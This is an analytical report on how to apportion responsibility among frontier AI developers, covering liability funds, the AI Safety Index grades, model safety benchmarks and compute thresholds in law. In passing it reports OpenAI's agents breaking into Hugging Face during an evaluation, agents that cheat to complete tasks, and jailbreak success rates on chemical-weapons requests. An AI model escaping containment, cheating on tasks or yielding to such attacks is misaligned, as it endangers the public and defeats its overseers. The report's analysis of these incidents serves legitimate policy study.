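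Whether Anthropic should be held responsible for that half point is a moral question. OpenAI's managers could have declined to speed up, and we normally hold people responsible for their own decisions. But a company that knows its rivals will react can't treat the reaction as a surprise, and the law sometimes holds one party liable for what another freely does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures, and they would apply the same principle to AI companies whose systems others misuse. Extending it to rivals' reactions is harder, because an operator can secure its plant against intruders, but a company can be sure of not provoking its competitors only if it doesn't compete.

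Anthropic's defence is that it influences its rivals for the better. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the argument in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the size of the risks depends heavily on how developers build AI, and that many organisations can build it. By a "race to the top" he means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using something like market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

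Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei admits to many mistakes but says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. He also considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then develop the technology first.

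Zvi Mowshowitz replies to the essay in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic is running two races and drawing rivals into both. Its example may encourage them to adopt better practices, but its models also push them to build superintelligence sooner. He believes even the best available practices are woefully inadequate, which would make the harm outweigh the benefit. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can lead on safety while second in capability. If so, the race to the top doesn't justify building the most capable model.

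The recruitment mechanism also has a weakness. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job and know what Anthropic likes to hear, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits. He still likes the mechanism overall.

Anthropic recently promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise, which is the kind of imitation Amodei describes. But a weak version of a practice can spread as easily as a strong one. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

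Amodei's argument also implies that if Anthropic deserves credit for the safety practices its rivals copied, it bears some responsibility for the speed they copied too, because its influence works the same way in both cases. That influence could still have done more good than harm, but nobody has measured either.

### Contributor, beneficiary and ability to pay

After dividing a contribution among developers, we still have to decide who should pay for the damage. Philosophers who write about the costs of climate change usually discuss three principles for deciding this, and applying each one to AI would require a different measure.

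Under the contributor-pays principle, those who contribute to a harm are responsible for remedying it. This is fair to those who would otherwise have to remedy it, and it discourages people from causing harm. Applying the principle to AI requires a measure of contribution, such as compute if the harm builds up with activity, or capability if the harm depends on the best model available.

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, whoever gains from an activity should bear its costs, because it is unfair to keep the profits and leave the damage to others. Revenue, the obvious measure of gain, can mislead because developers pay much of it to the companies that rent them chips. A charge on developers' revenue alone would miss those companies, while a charge on everyone's revenue would count the same dollar twice, once when a customer pays OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays its cloud provider. A charge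 on profit would avoid the double counting, but a developer that reinvests everything it earns may report no profit for years.

Under the ability-to-pay principle, responsibility depends on the assets a developer has now, whatever it did in the past. Chips are only one kind of asset. Anthropic owns very few chips, but it reportedly sought a valuation as high as $2 trillion when it filed to sell shares, and a company worth anything like that could raise a great deal of money.

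In climate policy, these principles mostly identify the same countries. The United States grew rich partly by burning fossil fuels, so it ranks high on contribution, benefit and ability to pay, and philosophers can postpone deciding exactly how to weight them. In the AI industry, the principles identify different companies. OpenAI leads on contributions to the capability record, but Google has more assets, and the profits from the compute boom go partly to chipmakers and cloud companies that have set no records. Whoever designs a payment scheme for AI therefore has to choose between the principles or rank them.

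One possible order is to charge the contributor first and turn to everyone else only when its money runs out.

### Shared residual liability

This is roughly what Friedman proposes. He starts by noting that a catastrophe could cost more than any AI company has. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and one estimate of the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States is $16 trillion. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay the full damages "judgment proof". A company in that position has little financial reason to guard against losses it couldn't cover, and the victims bear the rest.

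His model is the state guaranty association, through which insurers cover the claims of a member that goes bankrupt. For AI, the scheme would work as follows:

1. A frontier company's system causes a catastrophe, and a court finds the company liable under ordinary law.
2. The company pays until it reaches a threshold. In the simplest version, that means until it can pay no more.
3. All the other frontier companies together pay the remainder.
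4. Each pays in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula estimates from inputs such as compute, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in its models.

Written as a formula, another company's payment is

payment = (damages − amount already paid) × own risk score ÷ sum of the other companies' risk scores.

Suppose a sixth developer causes $200 billion of damage and can pay only half. The five large developers then owe the remaining $100 billion. The table splits this sum, in billions of dollars, according to three measures from earlier sections. The figures are arithmetic on Epoch AI's estimates, with compute as of December 2025 and points for the capability record from GPT-4 to April 2026.

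| | Compute used | Compute owned by the company or its parent | Points for raising the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28 | almost 0 | 83 |
| Google DeepMind | 26 | 64 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 19 | almost 0 | 4 |
| Meta | 16 | 29 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Depending on the measure, OpenAI could owe most of the bill or almost none of it. Counting the compute each developer owns instead of the compute it uses would alone cut OpenAI's share by about $28 billion and shift most of that to Google. Friedman does not fix a formula, and his list of inputs is shorter in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (2025), which mentions compute and revenue but not parameters. Leaving parameters out seems wise, since he warns that a safety rule tied to a fixed parameter count would soon miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

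The formula also affects incentives. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, so that each has a reason to reduce its risk. But compute, parameters and revenue mostly measure size, so a developer would owe the same amount whether it doubled its safety spending or cut its safety team. Friedman compares the scheme to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks according to financial and risk metrics. An AI formula would need some measure of conduct to have the same effect.

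Even with a crude formula, companies would have a reason to watch one another, because each could lose money from a rival's mistake. They might set up a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done, or agree on audits and safety practices. They might also share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour, which are hard to profit from because others can easily copy them. Antitrust law could hinder such agreements, so Friedman suggests writing an explicit exemption into the statute.

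One worry is that companies will take more risks if their rivals have to pay for the consequences, so the threshold at which rivals start paying matters. In the example, the responsible company pays $100 billion before anyone else pays anything. If rivals instead had to pay everything above $50 billion, they would owe $150 billion, and the responsible company would keep $50 billion that it could have paid. Friedman thinks the higher threshold is the cleanest way to limit the problem. He also sees a case for a lower one, since bankruptcy might interrupt valuable safety research or deliver the company's staff and technology to a less scrupulous buyer. The rivals' payments could then be loans that the responsible company must repay. He adds that the existing system already shifts part of the cost to the public, who can't inspect a laboratory as well as its competitors can.

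The scheme depends on courts being willing to find the first company liable. Friedman acknowledges that if they rarely do, nobody will fear the residual bill. The scheme also can't collect more than the whole industry can pay. Nuclear power has a similar problem, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an American nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap makes quick compensation possible but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. A $16 trillion catastrophe would probably exceed what the AI industry could pay, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest however the companies had divided their part.

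### A fund modelled on climate cost recovery

Shared residual liability applies only when one identifiable company has caused a catastrophe, and many harms don't fit that description. If AI leads to a gradual increase in cyberattacks, it may be impossible to say which model contributed to which attack. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, suggests following the example of American states that have tried to charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage in proportion to their emissions, without linking any company to a particular flood.

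Frazier would charge both AI laboratories and large companies that adopt AI quickly. If attacks increase and a meaningful fraction can be traced to advances in AI, the developers of the models would repay part of what governments spent on recovery. If adoption causes unemployment, the employers that contributed most would help pay for support and retraining. He argues that both groups have a choice, since a laboratory can hold back a model that would help attackers and an employer can introduce AI slowly.

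Frazier uses a comparison to cars to answer the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay. A manufacturer isn't responsible for an accident that is entirely the driver's fault, but it is responsible for a defective car, and he would treat a model that is easily misused to cause serious harm as defective. Deciding what counts as a defect is harder for a model, because the same capabilities that make it useful to a defender can help an attacker.

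Frazier thinks dividing the cost may be easier than people expect, because in 2024 a handful of companies had released the most advanced and popular models. But he doesn't propose a formula, and he advises lawmakers to watch how the states manage. Vermont and New York have since taken quite different approaches.

Both laws cover fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions during a set period. Both impose strict liability, which O'Grady (2024), in *Section by Section Summary with House Changes*, explains as liability that comes from the nature of an activity and does not depend on intention or fault. (Amodei's position is quite different. He wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault.) The laws differ in how they calculate shares. The Vermont Legislature's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery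 Program* uses

company's bill = cost to Vermont × company's emissions ÷ emissions from all fossil fuels extracted or refined in the period.

The New York State Senate's *The climate change adaptation cost recovery program* fixes the total in advance and uses

company's bill = $75 billion × company's emissions above a billion tonnes ÷ all liable companies' emissions above a billion tonnes.

In Vermont, a company responsible for 2% of emissions pays 2% of the cost, and the state covers the small producers' share. In New York, the liable companies must pay the entire $75 billion, including the small producers' share. Subtracting the first billion tonnes from each company's emissions also favours companies just over that threshold. A company with 5 billion tonnes has two and a half times the emissions of one with 2 billion, but pays four times as much.

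We can apply both formulas to a $10 billion AI bill, using each developer's compute at the end of 2025 in place of emissions. The world's total was about 20 million H100e. For the New York formula, we assume a threshold of half a million H100e. The results are in billions of dollars.

| | Vermont's formula | New York's formula |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.8 | 3.0 |
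| Anthropic | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Left for the public | 6.9 | 0 |

Both columns use the same measure and give the same ranking, but OpenAI pays almost four times as much under New York's formula, while SpaceXAI's bill hardly changes. A fund that followed the climate laws more closely would count compute over a whole period, because Vermont counts emissions from 1995 to 2024 and New York from 2000 to 2024. OpenAI and DeepMind would then owe nearly equal amounts, since their estimated cumulative compute is almost the same. If the fund charged for unemployment instead, compute would be the wrong measure, and employers would pay according to the jobs they had replaced.

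The climate laws also contain two rules that would be useful where ownership in AI overlaps. If one company extracts oil and another refines it, the state can reduce the refiner's bill to avoid charging both for the same barrel. An AI fund would need a similar rule for chips that one company owns and another uses, such as those in Colossus 1. Under the second rule, a liable company that owns at least 10% of another must add its ownership share of the other's emissions to its own. An AI version would make an investor with 15% of Anthropic responsible for 15% of Anthropic's compute. This could extend liability to some of the technology companies that fund developers but don't build leading models themselves.

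It is uncertain whether American states can run such funds. Two federal judges struck down New York's law, on 31 August and 23 September 2026. The second judge found that the law conflicts with the national Clean Air Act and with the federal government's control of foreign affairs (Mondaq, *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued*). In the first case, New York had argued that it was seeking compensation for past emissions, not regulating them. According to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York's Climate Change* (2026), that judge saw no important difference, and the state gave notice of appeal in both cases on 23 October.

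The rulings apply directly only to New York, but Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) notes that they could show the industry how to challenge similar laws elsewhere. An AI fund would not conflict with the Clean Air Act, but it could still fail if Congress passed an AI law that overrode state rules. A charge on Chinese developers might also raise the same foreign-affairs objection. Vermont's law, which Frazier recommended watching, was still in effect after the second New York ruling, while a court challenge to it was pending.

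## Do rankings of safety conduct name the same companies?

Of the five developers that used the most compute in 2025, Anthropic expanded its compute fastest and also has the best safety grade. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ranks the five in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which it still calls xAI). Their order by compute growth is the same, except that Meta ranks above Google DeepMind. A critic who blames the fastest-growing developer would therefore blame the one that the index grades highest.

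These critics are judging different things. The index's reviewers grade conduct by the same standards for every company, whatever its size. A very large developer can therefore earn a good grade even if the total remaining risk from all its activity exceeds that of a small, careless one. A company's contribution affects only whether it gets a grade. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models are and whether they keep investing in new ones, and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the world's AI compute, are not included.

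### The grades

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release. The indicators belong to six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers a company's published rules for handling dangerous models.
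- Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance covers company structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers openness and positions on regulation.

The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside reviewers, who graded the domains closest to their expertise. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0.

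| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
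| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some of these differences are tiny. OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute gives it a C+ in one place in its text. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. But if four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given a company a full letter more, the company's overall score would be 1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.04, higher. That would be enough to give OpenAI a C+ or to swap Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

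The best grade is only a C+, so first place is also a modest achievement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic still has the best grade for its framework. That grade is based on Anthropic's own rules and can't easily account for a company's influence on its rivals' rules.

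The grades also omit important later events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the breach did not affect OpenAI's C for current harms. The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to admit outside evaluators did not affect the grades either.

### The order under other weights

The overall score weights the six domains equally, but a reader who cares most about one kind of harm has reason to weight them differently. If only current harms count, Anthropic stays first, followed by OpenAI and DeepMind with a C each. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud come next, and Meta, which ties with DeepSeek at D-, falls from fourth place to sixth or seventh. If only existential safety counts, Anthropic and OpenAI both get a D+, but Anthropic is still first because the institute puts it ahead in every domain except risk assessment.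 DeepMind is third, and the other six all fail, so their order is unknown.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind stay in the top three under any set of weights, because each has a better grade than each of the other six companies in every domain. Anthropic's first place is nearly as secure. OpenAI scores higher only in risk assessment, and the difference there must be less than 0.4 points, since both have a C+. If the other five domains were weighted equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first.

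Meta's fourth place is less secure. Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud would overtake it if current harms carried roughly 40–50% of the weight instead of 17%. SpaceXAI, seventh overall, would be fifth if we counted only risk assessment or only safety frameworks. Even with the original weights, Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, 0.68 to 0.57, if we average the published letter grades instead of the institute's unrounded scores.

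We can't recalculate the weights inside a domain, and these matter a lot for current harms, where four of the nine indicators are benchmarks of how models behave and another covers incidents. Reviewers criticised SpaceXAI over reports that people used its Grok models to produce sexual images of minors on a large scale, and Meta over its record on children's safety. They also cited lawsuits alleging that chatbots connected with OpenAI and Google contributed to deaths. A chatbot with ten times as many users will probably be involved in more such cases even if its developer is just as careful, so this part of the grade partly measures how many users a company has.

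Military use is another indicator in the same domain. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Anthropic still has the best grade for current harms. Someone who thinks such deaths outweigh any benchmark result could reasonably reject that grade. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI and Mistral have also sought defence partnerships. Giving military use more weight would be fair only if the reviewers examined the other companies as closely.

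### Developers that publish their weights

The French company Mistral comes last overall. It publishes the weights of many of its models, and companies that do this can object that the index suits closed models better than open ones. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents users from retraining a model until its safeguards stop working. A developer can control retraining on its own service but has little control over what people do with weights they have downloaded.

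This objection explains only part of Mistral's result. Even a perfect 4.0 for current harms, the domain that contains the retraining indicator, would raise Mistral's overall score to at most 1.0, still below Meta's 1.32. Mistral also has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from having either. Openness also doesn't clearly justify a lower standard, because a developer can't recall published weights and so arguably needs to test them more thoroughly before release.

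### Grading only what companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence makes poor practice hard to tell apart from poor disclosure. It can't verify what companies report and has to assume that they are truthful. It also can't assess how well they protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely say. If reviewers give no credit for undisclosed practices, then roughly

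grade = quality of practices × share disclosed.

Suppose one company's practices deserve a 3.0 but it discloses only half of them, while another's deserve a 2.0 and it discloses 80%. The first would score 1.5 and the second 1.6, so the less careful company would rank higher.

The institute also sent every company a survey of 35 questions. The five companies that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, hold the first five places, and the four that did not answer hold the last four. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, but one indicator out of 37 overall is too little to explain this split. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, and their answers may also have raised their grades by giving reviewers evidence they would otherwise have lacked. This was the first edition in which SpaceXAI did not answer, and it fell from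 fourth place to seventh. We can't tell how much of the fall was due to not answering, but the reviewers had other reasons for low grades, including large gaps in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of its models relates to their internal use. It said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. A rival that does the same but doesn't disclose it avoids this criticism. Graders could reduce the incentive to stay silent by assuming the worst plausible answer when a company gives none, but that would penalise small companies that have less to report.

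The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies, which may mean that they treat whistleblowers well or that nobody dares to complain.

Chinese companies are also hard to compare with American ones, because they tend to follow government rules and standards where American companies publish voluntary commitments. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. It also says that Alibaba Cloud's and Z.ai's ratings largely reflect this regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. Whether they should get credit depends on the purpose of the grade. A legally required safeguard protects users as well as a voluntary one does, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would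 behave if the law changed.

Some indicators concern a company's opinions more than its precautions. One is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could handle its own models very carefully and still oppose such a ban.

### Testing models instead of grading companies

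eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Testers can measure part of this safety without relying on what companies disclose.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a safety index for models on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five evaluations of how models respond to harmful requests and to harmless ones on similar subjects. It focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as chemical weapons and child abuse, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias. One evaluation uses common tricks for getting round a refusal.

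The score rewards answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Refusing harmful requests counts for more. If it counted twice as much in a weighted average, a model that refused every request would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 92.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models on its own machines, without the extra filters a developer might use to block dangerous requests. This is a realistic test of what a determined criminal could do, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filters out. But an open-weight developer gets no credit for good filters on its own service, so the result is a better measure of how dangerous the model is than of how careful the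 company is.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a wider range of behaviour. Gray Swan, which specialises in testing AI for harmful capabilities, writes its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. By early December, Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed. Another counts how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios.

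On the chemical benchmark, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Both models were among the tracker's newest in November. These rates look low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁰ ≈ 13% for Astra and 1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁰ ≈ 44% for Neon.

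After a hundred attempts, the chances would be about 76% and over 99%. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick is likely to resist similar ones, so the true figures may well be lower. The developer could also notice the repeated attempts and close the account.

OpenAI ranks ahead of DeepMind here, as in the institute's index, but one model from each company is weak evidence. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that models differ widely in how safely they behave as autonomous agents and that open-weight models do worst. This broadly matches the institute's ranking, where most companies in the lower half have published weights. The agreement isn't surprising, since the institute's grade for current harms also depends partly on model benchmarks.

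To rank companies by tests of their models, we would have to decide how to combine the results for each company. A company's newest model might be the best guide to its present standards, but a criminal would choose whichever capable model had the weakest safeguards. A company that improved every new release but kept selling an old, vulnerable model would rank much higher if judged by its newest model than by its most vulnerable one.

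Model tests also leave out much of what the institute grades. A model's record of refusing harmful requests is weak evidence of whether its developer can contain it during an evaluation, which OpenAI failed to do in the Hugging Face breach, and even weaker evidence of whether employees can safely report such failures.

### Adjusting conduct for size

If two developers have the same grade, the grade gives no reason to blame one more than the other, but one with ten times the compute may create ten times the risk. In the same way, a speeding bus driver is no more reckless than a speeding motorist but endangers more people. Whether the grade should count for less therefore depends on whether we want to judge the company's character or its effect on the world.

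We can test a simple adjustment for the effect. It treats the distance from an A as the part of the risk that a developer has not dealt with, and multiplies that by compute:

remaining risk = compute × (4.0 − score).

For OpenAI, with 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and a score of 2.28, this gives 1.74 × 1.72 = 2.99. The table shows each developer's share of the five developers' total under this formula and under two alternatives in which each grade point reduces the risk by a constant factor. The shares are calculated from Epoch AI's medians and the institute's scores, and may not sum to 100% because of rounding.

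| | Distance from an A | Each point halves the risk | Each point cuts the risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 23% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 24% | 21% | 4% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| SpaceXAI | 17% | 23% | 65% |
| Anthropic | 13% | 11% | 1% |

DeepMind has the largest share by a narrow margin when we measure the distance from an A, although SpaceXAI has a far worse grade. If each grade point halves the risk, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have nearly equal shares. If each point cuts the risk tenfold, SpaceXAI accounts for about two thirds of the total. Anthropic has the smallest share in every column because it has the best grade and less compute than OpenAI or DeepMind.

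The order of the other four therefore depends mostly on how much safer a grade point makes a developer, which nobody has measured. The institute's reviewers used letter grades to express their judgement and did not estimate probabilities of harm. The distance-from-an-A formula also assumes that a developer with an A poses no risk, which is hard to believe of any frontier developer.

The same assumptions determine how much better a large company would have to behave to offset its size. Suppose a small developer scores a C, or 2.0, and a larger one uses ten times as much compute. If risk is measured by the distance from an A, the larger developer would need a 3.8 to create no more risk than the small one. If each additional point cuts the risk tenfold, it would need only a B, or 3.0. If each point only halves the risk, it would need a 5.3, which is above the top of the scale, so even the highest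 score would not offset its size.

Compute may also be the wrong thing to multiply by. For misuse that depends on the most dangerous available model, a careless developer with one very capable model could matter more than a careless developer running weaker models on far more chips. Some domains don't scale with size at all. For example, a company needs only one whistleblowing policy whether it has a thousand chips or a million, so multiplying a bad policy's score by compute gives a number with no clear meaning.

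Another approach is to keep the grades as they are but expect more of larger developers, which can better afford outside audits and large safety teams. A regulator might accept a C from a small company but require a B from one with computing power equivalent to more than a million H100 chips. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were above that level at the end of 2025 and Meta's laboratory was right at it, but none of the four has a B overall.

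## Which measures do laws use to decide who must answer?

Existing laws that require more of larger AI developers define "larger" mainly by the compute used to train a single model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve the heaviest duties for companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of these thresholds depends on how many chips a company owns, how fast its compute is growing or how carefully it behaves.

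A legal threshold turns a measure into a yes or no. A developer whose largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ranks far above one whose largest took 1.1 × 10²⁶, but both are over the American threshold and have the same duties. A developer at 0.9 × 10²⁶ has none of those duties, although its model may be almost identical to the one at 1.1 × 10²⁶. Measurement errors therefore matter only near the threshold, which helps because compute is hard to estimate. The choice of measure matters more than in a ranking, because a company below the threshold is left out entirely instead of being placed lower on a list.

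### The European and American thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the threshold in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and the number of businesses that use it.

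California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such a developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for each new model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of using its models internally.

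An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same owner. Google's revenue therefore counts towards Google DeepMind's total, but a minority investor's revenue doesn't count towards the developer's. This definition is narrower than the climate laws' ownership rule, which applies from a 10% stake.

The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. This helps explain why the threshold applies to a single model, because a disaster of that kind depends more on the most dangerous system available than on all the computing a company has done. The law mostly doesn't cover harms that build up gradually.

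New York's RAISE Act now has the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and then signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

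An earlier version of the Act used a cumulative measure. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a "large developer" under that version as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A company that had passed $100 million would have stayed above it even after it stopped training. Under the revenue measure, a company whose sales drop below $500 million is free of the heavier duties the following year.

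Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the requirements for a safety framework and independent audits start a year later. Audits would partly address a weakness of the safety grades, which depend on companies describing their own practices truthfully. Another law firm, Akerman, estimates that SB 315 applies to perhaps a dozen companies, including all five developers compared above.

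The figure of 10²⁶ comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on taking office. The order had a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required companies to report any computing cluster above a certain speed, even if they never trained a model on it. The current thresholds in Europe and the three states do not cover companies merely for possessing chips.

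### Who is covered and who is missed

Four invented companies show the differences between the thresholds:

- A rich company has $10 billion in revenue, and its best model took only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
- A start-up has no revenue and has done one run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's rough price of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the run cost about $140 million.
- An adapter has $1 billion in revenue. It took another company's model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and trained it further with 10²⁵ FLOP.
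- A cloud owner has a million chips but trains no models and controls no company that does.

| | EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | States, basic duties: 10²⁶ FLOP | States, heavier duties: 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | New York's earlier version: 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start-up | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adapter | The model is over, but who answers for it is a separate question | Unclear | Unclear | No |
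| Cloud owner | No | No | No | No |

The rich company resembles some real developers. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train is right, the record-setting model falls below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and is not a frontier model under the American definitions. OpenAI would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but it would not have to produce a risk summary for a model like GPT-5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about the European threshold and a tenth of the American one.

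The start-up has to publish basic facts about its model but not an assessment of what malicious users could do with it. The danger doesn't depend on the company's sales, so this exemption is hard to defend on grounds of risk alone. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that they may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. If the start-up's revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, the heavier duties would still not begin until January 2028.

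The adapter's position in California depends on how a court would read two definitions. One counts the original training run toward a modified model's compute, which would put the adapter over the threshold after even a little extra training. The other describes a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the adapter itself used only 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a clearer rule. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, fine-tuning a covered model would have made it a distinct model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well above what the adapter used.

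No threshold in the table covers the cloud owner, although the owner could cut off a dangerous customer. Heim and Koessler are open to using compute thresholds to decide which cloud companies must check who their customers are. They consider a high threshold justified there because it would affect only a handful of companies.

### A fixed threshold in a growing industry

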